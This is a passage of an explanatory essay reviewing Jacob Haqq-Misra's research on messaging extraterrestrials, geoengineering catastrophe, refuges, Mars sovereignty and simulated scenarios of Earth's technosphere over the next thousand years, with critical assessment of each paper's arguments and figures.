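| Arecibo planetary radar, narrow bandwidth | 200,000 |
| PAVE PAWS, a US military radar | 60,000 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 |
| Lone Signal's messages | 1.5 |
| Mobile phones and other broadband signals | 0.03 at most |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so this receiver could not pick up the sponsor's messages even there. Haqq-Misra and colleagues concluded that such weak messages add no meaningful risk and should continue, because they are cheap and interest the public. Lone Signal probably welcomed the conclusion, although it depends on the company's messages being too weak to matter.

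A powerful, sustained transmission is different, because it could reach someone who would otherwise not have noticed us. The paper sets out its value as

*U* = *p*⟨*M*⟩ + *M*ₘ − *C*

Here *p* is the chance of detection, ⟨*M*⟩ is the expected effect of the aliens' response, *M*ₘ covers side benefits such as education, and *C* is the cost. The full version also sets the first term to zero if civilisations die out before a reply could arrive. The expected effect is the probability of a good response times its benefit, minus the probability of a bad one times its harm. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, a good response must be more than 100 times as likely as a bad one for contact to be worthwhile. Nobody knows any of these numbers. In 2013 the team left the question open and suggested that further searches and theoretical work might help.

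By the end of the decade, Haqq-Misra no longer thought so. In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), which *Futures* published in 2019, he claimed to prove that we can't know whether contact with aliens would be good or bad without discovering them. His argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Haqq-Misra imagined a machine that takes in all our evidence and tries to judge whether contact would be beneficial, and a second machine that halts only if the first reaches a verdict. He argued that whether we can get an answer is therefore a question about halting, and so undecidable.

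The proof fails because the reduction runs in the wrong direction. To show that a problem is undecidable, one has to show that solving it would also solve the halting problem. Turning the problem into a question about halting doesn't show this, since the same can be done with easy problems. For example, one can write a program that halts only if 7 is prime, though it is easy to check whether 7 is prime.

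The remaining argument is the informal one that we cannot learn what unknown aliens want from anything we can currently observe. Haqq-Misra credits it to the astronomer Alan Penny and says some readers may find it obvious. I find it plausible, but it is a claim about the evidence we have, not a theorem. Even a detection might not settle the matter, because a signal might not reveal its sender's intentions.

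Haqq-Misra described three policies for acting without knowing whether contact would help or harm. "Precautionary malevolence" assumes that contact would do harm, and so rules out METI at least until SETI succeeds. "Assumed benevolence" assumes a net benefit and supports transmitting if the cost is reasonable. His own proposal, "preliminary neutrality", assumes an expected effect of zero. Anyone willing to pay may then transmit, and SETI continues as funds allow. If either succeeds, all METI stops while the world discusses what to do. In 2023, on The Planetary Society's podcast *Space Policy Edition*, he still held that the outcome cannot be known in advance.

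He mainly argued against a moratorium on METI until we know more, which he said would amount to a ban until SETI succeeds. But Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, called for a moratorium until there is an international consensus. People can reach a consensus about a risk they cannot measure, so even a valid proof would not refute their position. Their demand is partly about who is entitled to take that risk on everyone's behalf, whereas preliminary neutrality leaves the choice to whoever owns a transmitter.

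On the other side, Douglas Vakoch, the head of METI International, wants to transmit to test whether a deliberate signal gets a reply. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) sets this argument against the opponents' charge of "reckless endangerment of all mankind". Supporters of METI also argue that our radio leakage has already given us away. The table above supports them for ordinary television out to about 50 light years. Radar reaches much further, but only in narrow beams that sweep across a small part of the sky, so a powerful message aimed at a particular star could still reveal us to anyone there.

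### Catastrophes on Earth

Haqq-Misra and Baum also used scenarios to study disasters on Earth. *Double Catastrophe* (2013), by Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, examines the danger from stratospheric aerosol injection, which would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. The paper cites an estimated cost of as little as several billion dollars a year, against trillions in total for mirrors in space. But the particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them.

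In this scenario, greenhouse gases warm the planet, and governments inject aerosols into the atmosphere to offset the warming while emissions continue. Then a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster causes society to collapse, and nobody can keep the injections going. The offset warming returns at around 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate at the time of writing, when survivors are already struggling to find food and shelter, and at worst humanity dies out.

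Earlier economic studies had considered what would happen if the injections stopped, but not why they would stop. A functioning society would have good reason to continue, so the authors looked for an event that would make it unable to. The risk therefore also depends on events unrelated to climate. Haqq-Misra told Baum he had been surprised to learn that the chance of an inadvertent nuclear strike could be as high as 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one strike in a century would be 63 per cent. If, for illustration, one strike in ten ended the injections, the chance of an interruption over the century would be about 10 per cent.

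The paper does not conclude that geoengineering is always a mistake. The decision depends on whether this double blow or climate change left alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe, and the authors had no firm estimate of either likelihood. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* reports that researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable a sudden stop would be.

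One of the paper's suggestions was to build communities that could support themselves through a catastrophe. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) developed this idea in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*. Sealed refuges are meant to keep a small group alive if a disaster makes the surface deadly, so that its members can come out later and rebuild civilisation.

For that to work, the refuge needs surface-independence, the authors' term for the ability to keep going without any exchange with the surface. An underground refuge would have to produce food without sunlight, deal with its own waste and avoid overheating. GCRI (2020), the institute Baum co-founded, lists nearby rock, groundwater or a surrounding glacier as places to send the heat. A refuge on the Moon or another planet would be better isolated but very expensive. The authors suggested cutting the cost by adding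 refuges to missions that would happen anyway for science, politics or commerce.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead has doubted that refuges are worth the money, because some disasters would leave so many survivors that a refuge would hardly matter, and others would kill the people inside it too. Refuges would help only in disasters between these extremes, and some isolated populations already exist. Baum later found that less isolation may be enough in a pandemic. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study in which he and Vanessa Adams judged China and Western Australia to have been successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Such isolation does not help against a disaster such as nuclear winter, where the danger is a lack of sunlight and food.

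### An independent Mars

In *Sovereign Mars* (2022), Haqq-Misra was more interested in how a Mars settlement would be governed than in its possible use as a refuge. He argues for "liberating" Mars as a sovereign planet, which Minnesota Alumni describes as an important first step towards avoiding the mistakes of colonialism on Earth. The subtitle, *Transforming Our Values through Space Settlement*, suggests a larger hope that settlers could develop their own values. They would have little chance of this if governments or companies on Earth wrote their laws and owned their homes.

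The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 supports his case for an independent Mars in one respect, because it forbids any country to claim sovereignty over a celestial body, including Mars. But the treaty also leaves each country with jurisdiction over the spacecraft it has registered and the people aboard, and makes it responsible for what its companies do in space. Equipment landed on Mars still belongs to its owners. Settlers would therefore arrive under the authority of several governments on Earth, and the treaty has no procedure for releasing them from it. Independence would require those governments to give up powers they now hold.

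Money is probably the harder problem. A young settlement would depend on Earth for spare parts and medicines, so its suppliers could pressure even a formally independent government. Investors would also have less reason to pay for a settlement they could not own or control. Delaying independence until Mars could support itself would ease both difficulties, but by then Earth's governments and companies might have spent decades establishing the kind of rule Haqq-Misra wants to prevent.

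Haqq-Misra does not want to live on Mars himself. He told Minnesota Alumni that before he wrote the book he had been "marginally excited" about going, but that the thought of standing on Mars and seeing Earth as a point of light now terrifies him.

### Studying UAP

In their 2020 and 2021 articles, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu called for scientific research into UAP without claiming that aliens are visiting. Haqq-Misra says he does not know what the objects are, and that asking whether they are Chinese or extraterrestrial is the wrong place to start. He wants scientists to work out how to study the sightings before they favour any explanation.

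A sceptic can reply that some sightings will always remain unexplained, however ordinary their causes. A witness or a single camera often cannot establish an object's distance, which is needed to work out its size or speed. A nearby balloon may look the same as a distant aircraft. On this view, the unsolved cases are the ones with the worst data, and studying them is unlikely to reveal anything new.

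Haqq-Misra could accept most of that, since poor data is his reason for wanting better instruments. The disagreement is over how much effort the subject deserves, and his neutrality is harder to maintain on that question. To design a detector, scientists need some idea of how large, fast or bright its targets might be, and to decide what to spend on it, they must judge how likely it is to find something new.

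## Scenarios and simulations of Earth's next thousand years

Astronomers who look for technology on distant planets need some idea of what a technosphere might look like, and Earth's is the only known example. Most have extrapolated from a present trend, such as pollution or energy use, without asking what kind of society would sustain it. Haqq-Misra has instead used futures studies, a field that develops several self-consistent scenarios rather than one forecast. Governments and companies use such scenarios to plan, usually years or decades ahead. With Kopparapu and George Profitiliotis, a colleague at BMSIS, he extended the method to a thousand years.

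### From 5,760 combinations to ten futures

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu began with three questions about a future society: whether resources are scarce or abundant, whether power lies with one ruler, a few, everyone or nobody, and whether society is hierarchical or distributed. The answers combine in 16 ways (2 × 4 × 2).

The team then took the answers two at a time and scored each pair from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly consistent). Rejecting a pair removes every combination that contains it. They decided, for example, that rule by one person cannot coexist with a distributed society, which removed two of the 16 at once. After they had rejected eight of the 20 pairs, three societies remained:

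- scarcity, one ruler and a hierarchy
- scarcity, a few rulers and a hierarchy, which is closest to the present
- abundance, power shared by all and a distributed society

For technology they asked five questions: how far the technosphere overlaps with the biosphere, how many centres it has in space, whether anyone plans it, whether machines deal with one another without people, and how small its connected parts are. The possible answers gave 360 combinations. Here they kept only pairs with the top score, which left 11 combinations, and sorted these into six groups of similar cases. Combining three societies with 11 technologies gave 33 futures. The team judged 16 of them culturally coherent and merged those in the same group, leaving ten.

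The researchers used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to put the combinations into ordinary language, draft arguments for and against the consistency of each pair, and later write a description of 300 to 500 words for each future. They checked the arguments, set the final scores, and chose the groups and the names. They reported that Claude saved a lot of time but made some mistaken assessments, which they corrected. When a description broke one of the scenario's rules, they prompted Claude again until the description complied, then edited it.

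The team made these judgements itself, and some of them are political. None of the remaining futures combines abundance with a dictator, or scarcity with widely shared power. The set therefore can't show whether abundance favours democracy, because the team decided that when it scored the pairs. The stricter threshold for technology also affected which futures remained.

Next the team worked out what each society would build. They assumed that humans had neither died out nor split into new species, and that no aliens had interfered. They gave each inhabited planet a population and asked how its people met basic needs, starting with subsistence and protection. They used the answers to estimate land use, then scaled today's pollution to match. In the "Ouroboros" scenario, industrial pollution is 7.8 times the present level. Human activity now adds about 1.9 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides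 to a natural level of 0.1, so the future level is 0.1 + 7.8 × 1.9, or about 15 parts per billion.

| Future | Main features | Energy use (today = 1) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | An autocrat rations resources on a heavily urban Earth | 3 | 0.12% |
| Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources, with cities on the Moon and Mars | 13 | 0.26% |
| Golden Age | Abundance and decentralised power, with Earth still the hub | 1.3 | None |
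| Living with the Land | Subsistence with simple tools, after the peak of technology | 0.05 | None |
| Transhumanism | Abundance, a redesigned biosphere and a habitable Mars | 5 | None |
| Sword of Damocles | Nanotechnology runs a fragile biosphere | 33 | 0.35% |
| Restoration | Simple technology repairs the damage after a collapse | 0.5 | None |
| Ouroboros | Oligarchs rule between repeated collapses | 3 | Oscillates |
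| Deus Ex Machina | An AI civilisation spreads through the solar system | 17,000 | 0.98% |
| Out of Eden | Opponents of technology keep Earth pristine while its supporters live in space | 3 | None |

Haqq-Misra and colleagues call all ten scenarios plausible but assign them no probabilities. They also warn against using the number of scenarios that share a feature to estimate how common it is. For example, nine of the ten leak radio signals, but that doesn't mean 90 per cent of technospheres would.

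### The two futures that turn on AI

In "Ouroboros", named after the snake that eats its own tail, oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe. They extract what they can from Earth and hope to transcend the human condition before the next collapse. Specialised tools improve, but people lose their understanding of whole systems. The very rich have bunkers underground and on the Moon, while everyone else can only hope that technology will keep things stable. After a thousand years, this civilisation is in its third period of growth, with spaceflight at about the level of the Apollo missions. The Blue Marble Space Institute of Science's summary on the project website does not include a cause for the catastrophe.

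"Deus Ex Machina" has a happier outcome for humans. Sentient AI emerges, leaves Earth and builds megastructures across the solar system, leaving behind a few technological "gifts" that provide people with abundance without polluting the planet. This is the only one of the ten futures with rapid growth and the only one with parts of a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures much of a star's light. Because AI drives the growth, Haqq-Misra and his co-authors conclude that rapid growth is not an inherent feature of human futures.

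The figures for "Deus Ex Machina" are very rough. The team calculated energy use by multiplying population by 75 billion joules per person per year, enough for someone today to live well. But most of the scenario's population of 200 trillion is presumably artificial, and there is no particular reason to think an artificial mind would need the same amount of energy. The scenario also includes faster-than-light travel, which makes it hard to call plausible.

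AI has a smaller role in other scenarios. For example, it runs asteroid mines in "Golden Age" and clears space debris in "Sword of Damocles". When the SETI Institute (2025) advertised an online conversation with Haqq-Misra about the ten futures, it mentioned collapse, expansion into space and detectability, but not AI.

### What a distant astronomer could see

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) imagined each future Earth orbiting a Sun-like star 10 parsecs away and asked which instruments might detect its technology.

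| Instrument | Sign | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable Worlds Observatory, NASA's planned space telescope for the 2040s | Raised carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide | Big Brother, Wild West, Golden Age, Living with the Land, Sword of Damocles, Restoration, Ouroboros |
| The same telescope | City lights | Big Brother, Transhumanism |
| Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory | Deliberate beacons | Big Brother, Transhumanism |
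| LIFE, a proposed mid-infrared space mission | CFCs and other industrial gases | Big Brother, Wild West, Golden Age, Sword of Damocles, Ouroboros |
| A telescope using the Sun as a gravitational lens | Structures covering much of a planet | Big Brother, Transhumanism, Sword of Damocles, Deus Ex Machina, Out of Eden |
| A probe flying past | Cities, farms and other structures | All ten |

The first row is the most optimistic. The abstract gives its total as up to eight futures, though the analysis lists seven. The row counts futures whose calculated spectra contain the gases, but the telescope might not be able to detect them in every case. Nobody has established whether a 6-metre mirror could detect even today's nitrogen dioxide. "Living with the Land" has less than a tenth of today's nitrogen oxides, and "Restoration" has about half. The three heavily polluted futures, with 20 to 200 times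 today's level, are much better candidates for detection.

At 10 parsecs, the Square Kilometre Array would need 50 milliseconds to detect a 100-billion-watt beacon broadcasting in every direction, and 8.5 minutes to detect a one-billion-watt beacon. The stronger beacon would use about 0.1 per cent of the civilisation's energy budget, a large share for a signal with no particular recipient.

The civilisation in "Ouroboros" is fairly conspicuous because it burns fuel and releases CFCs. The one in "Deus Ex Machina" is harder to detect. Its Earth has the same spectrum as Earth before farming, so astronomers might report that they had found life without technology, even though an AI civilisation occupies the rest of the system. Machinery covers Mars and fills the air of Venus, but astronomers would need images of the planets' surfaces to see it.

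The Sun could serve as a lens, because its gravity bends passing light to a focus. A telescope would have to travel to about 1,030 times Earth's distance from the Sun. There it could make an image 128 pixels across in about three days. Doubling the width multiplies the observing time by 64, so 256 pixels would take half a year and 512 pixels 33 years. Such a mission could study only one or a few planetary systems, so astronomers would need a good reason to choose the target beforehand.

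### The Kardashev scale as a ceiling

Kardashev wrote in 1964 that he saw no reason why growth in energy use should slow substantially. Haqq-Misra had questioned this in his sustainability solution, and the ten futures gave him a new way to do so. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, argue that Kardashev's types mark the most starlight a civilisation could collect within a given space, and that nothing obliges it to collect that much. They draw a line through the types:

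*E* ≈ 10^13.4 × *R*^1.5

Here *E* is the yearly energy limit in joules and *R* is the radius, in metres, of the region from which the civilisation can take resources. In "Deus Ex Machina", the fastest-growing future, that region reaches the edge of the solar system, about 2 × 10¹³ metres, and the formula allows roughly 2 × 10³³ joules a year. The civilisation has passed Kardashev's planetary level but uses 10²⁵ joules a year, less than a hundred-millionth of its limit. All ten futures expand through space faster than they increase their energy use.

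Waste heat is also a reason to expect civilisations to stay under the line. The second law of thermodynamics rules out perfect efficiency, so some of the collected energy always becomes heat, which eventually becomes dangerous on a planet. The paper cites an estimate that 1 per cent growth in energy use from today's level would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years, whatever the energy source.

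The formula is less reliable because it is a straight-line fit on a logarithmic graph, and it can be badly wrong between the types. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it allows about 1.5 × 10³⁰ joules a year, but a complete Dyson sphere of that radius would catch all the Sun's light, which is thousands of times more. Such a sphere would exceed what the paper calls a hard limit for civilisations that run on starlight.

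The ten futures also cannot show that real civilisations stay far below the limit, since the team chose the populations and territories in them. Haqq-Misra and his co-authors acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a bias in the method. The scenarios show only that one can describe a coherent long-term future without exponential growth. Anyone who assumes such growth therefore needs an argument for it.

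The paper also briefly suggests that general AI could conceivably improve efficiency so rapidly that technology would keep developing without an exponentially growing supply of energy. In "Deus Ex Machina", by contrast, AI causes energy use to soar.

### A model of collapse and recovery

The scenarios describe Earth at one moment, a thousand years from now. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated the years in between. Each civilisation has a level of technology, *T*, and a stock of resources, *R*. In an active year,

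*T*ₜ₊₁ = *T*ₜ + *r*

*R*ₜ₊₁ = *R*ₜ − *δ*

where *r* is yearly technological growth and *δ* is yearly resource use. The civilisation collapses when its resources run out. It can also collapse in any year with probability *h*, the hazard rate, which represents outside shocks. After a collapse,

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *cT*ₜ and *R*ₜ₊₁ = 0

where *c* is the fraction of technology that survives. Nothing happens for *d* years. Then resources return to *fR*₀, a fraction *f* of the original stock, and growth resumes. The duty cycle is the fraction of years in which the civilisation has any resources.

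"Ouroboros" is simple enough to work out by hand. It starts with 800 units, uses 1.3 a year, pauses for 70 years after a collapse and recovers 35 per cent of its original stock.

1. The first stock lasts 800 / 1.3 ≈ 615 years, so the first collapse comes around year 615.
2. After the pause, growth resumes around year 685 with 0.35 × 800 = 280 units.
3. These last 280 / 1.3 ≈ 215 years, so the second collapse comes around year 900.
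4. Growth resumes around year 970 and continues to the end of the simulation.

The civilisation is inactive for 140 of the 1,000 years, which gives a duty cycle of 0.86. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with small random changes to most of the inputs, and report an average of 0.87. The average is probably slightly higher because the second collapse sometimes comes so late that part of the pause falls after year 1000.

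Across the ten futures, duty cycles ranged from 0.38 for "Living with the Land" to 1.00 for "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden". "Transhumanism" avoided collapse in about two thirds of its runs. The other seven futures collapsed in every run, and "Big Brother is Watching" collapsed nearly ten times per run on average.

These results depend heavily on the inputs, which the authors say they derived from the stories, not from observation. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" cannot collapse because they use no resources and face no hazard. It is less clear why "Living with the Land" has the highest depletion rate of all ten, 2.5 units a year, when its people live simply and use a twentieth of today's energy. The original scenario paper described it as a stable society that might last for geological ages, and said the same could be true of every future except "Big Brother is Watching".

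To find out which inputs mattered most, Blanco and colleagues varied them one at a time in the seven futures that always collapsed. Resource use and the recovery fraction had the largest effect in all of them except "Sword of Damocles", where outside shocks dominated. The researchers suggest using resources more efficiently and keeping seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge so that survivors have more to rebuild with.

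That advice is sensible, but the ranking depends partly on the ranges tested. Resource use varied 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5 units a year. "Ouroboros" will last the full thousand years without a collapse if it uses less than 0.8 units a year, because 800 units then outlast the simulation. This arithmetic partly explains the abrupt improvement the authors found near certain thresholds. Technology has no effect on resources in the model, so an invention cannot save or ruin a civilisation. For the same reason, the duty cycle is unaffected by a discrepancy in the growth rate of "Deus Ex Machina", which is 0.0011 here but 0.98 per cent a year in the earlier paper cited as the source.

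The paper names AI misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as an example of an outside hazard, and lists AI safety research among the ways to reduce the hazard rate. Strangely, though, both futures that center on AI have a hazard rate of zero. The story of "Ouroboros" begins with an AI catastrophe, but its simulated civilization collapses only when resources run out. "Deus Ex Machina" also collapses only for lack of resources, by the same arithmetic around year 692 and again around year 1004, just after the simulation ends. Random variation moves the second collapse into the simulated period in enough runs to produce the reported average of about 1.5 collapses.

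When the sensitivity tests raised the hazard rate to 0.5 per cent a year in both futures, resources still mattered more. But a shock in this model causes the same pause and leaves the same fraction of resources as any other collapse. An AI catastrophe might be much worse, or permanent. Blanco and colleagues say that steady growth may not capture a transformation such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

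### How long technospheres last

Blanco and colleagues also offer their model as a partial answer to the Fermi paradox. If a civilisation is active only some of the time, then the period in which others could detect it is

*L* = *D* × *S*

where *D* is the duty cycle and *S* is the span of time considered. They suggest that the sky may be silent because most civilisations have low duty cycles, even if intelligent life is common.

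The duty cycles they found are not low enough for this. Even in the worst case, a duty cycle of 0.38, about 380 of 1,000 civilisations would be active at any time. They also support the idea by noting that most of the ten futures collapse, but Haqq-Misra and his co-authors had warned against this kind of counting in the first paper. Separate work that they cite offers stronger support, suggesting that signals that use a lot of energy tend to be short-lived.

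The radio astronomer Michael Garrett thinks AI could make the detectable period far shorter. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that technology improves exponentially at a rate *α*. We can detect a given kind of technology once it reaches a level *K*ₘᵢₙ, and lose it at *K*ₘₐₓ, when the civilisation moves on to something we can't recognise. The window lasts

*τ* = ln(*K*ₘₐₓ/*K*ₘᵢₙ) / *α*

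He takes the ratio of the two levels to be a million, which is about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every five years, the window is about 100 years. If self-improving AI pushes *α* to 1 per year or more, technology doubles about every eight months or faster, and the window is under 20 years. Earth's history gives some support for a short window, since much of our radio output moved within 50 years from a few powerful broadcasting stations to billions of weak mobile devices.

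Five of Haqq-Misra's ten scenarios reach a steady state, which challenges the assumption of endless growth. But this doesn't refute Garrett, because the growth he describes is in technical ability, and a civilisation could hold its population and energy use constant while replacing its technology every few years. The remark about efficient AI in the paper on limits allows for this possibility.

A better objection is that new technology does not necessarily make a civilisation harder to detect. In the "Deus Ex Machina" scenario, for example, technological progress removes every trace of industry from Earth's air but also covers Mars with machinery. Garrett concedes that an advanced AI might build stronger beacons, or leave old ones running for millennia, and he recommends looking for waste heat and large structures as well as radio signals.

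Haqq-Misra also co-authored the 2022 paper by Wright and colleagues that argued technosignatures may be long-lived, partly because technology can outlast its builders. The collapse paper accepts this and gives lifetimes for several technosignatures. Nitrogen dioxide disappears within days, CFC-11 lasts about 55 years and CFC-12 about 140. Carbon tetrafluoride, another industrial gas, lasts about 50,000 years, and satellites in high orbits can remain there for tens of thousands of years.

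For a sign that lasts *Tᵢ* years after a collapse, Blanco and colleagues give the chance of seeing it as

*p* = *D* + min(*Tᵢ*/*S*, 1 − *D*)

This adds the extra years only once, however often the civilisation collapses. For "Ouroboros", CFC-11 raises the chance from 0.87 to about 0.93. But the gas would linger after both collapses, and counting the extra years both times gives about 0.98. The correction matters even more for a civilisation like "Big Brother is Watching", which collapses nearly ten times but recovers after only about 40 years each time, when its CFCs would still be in the air.
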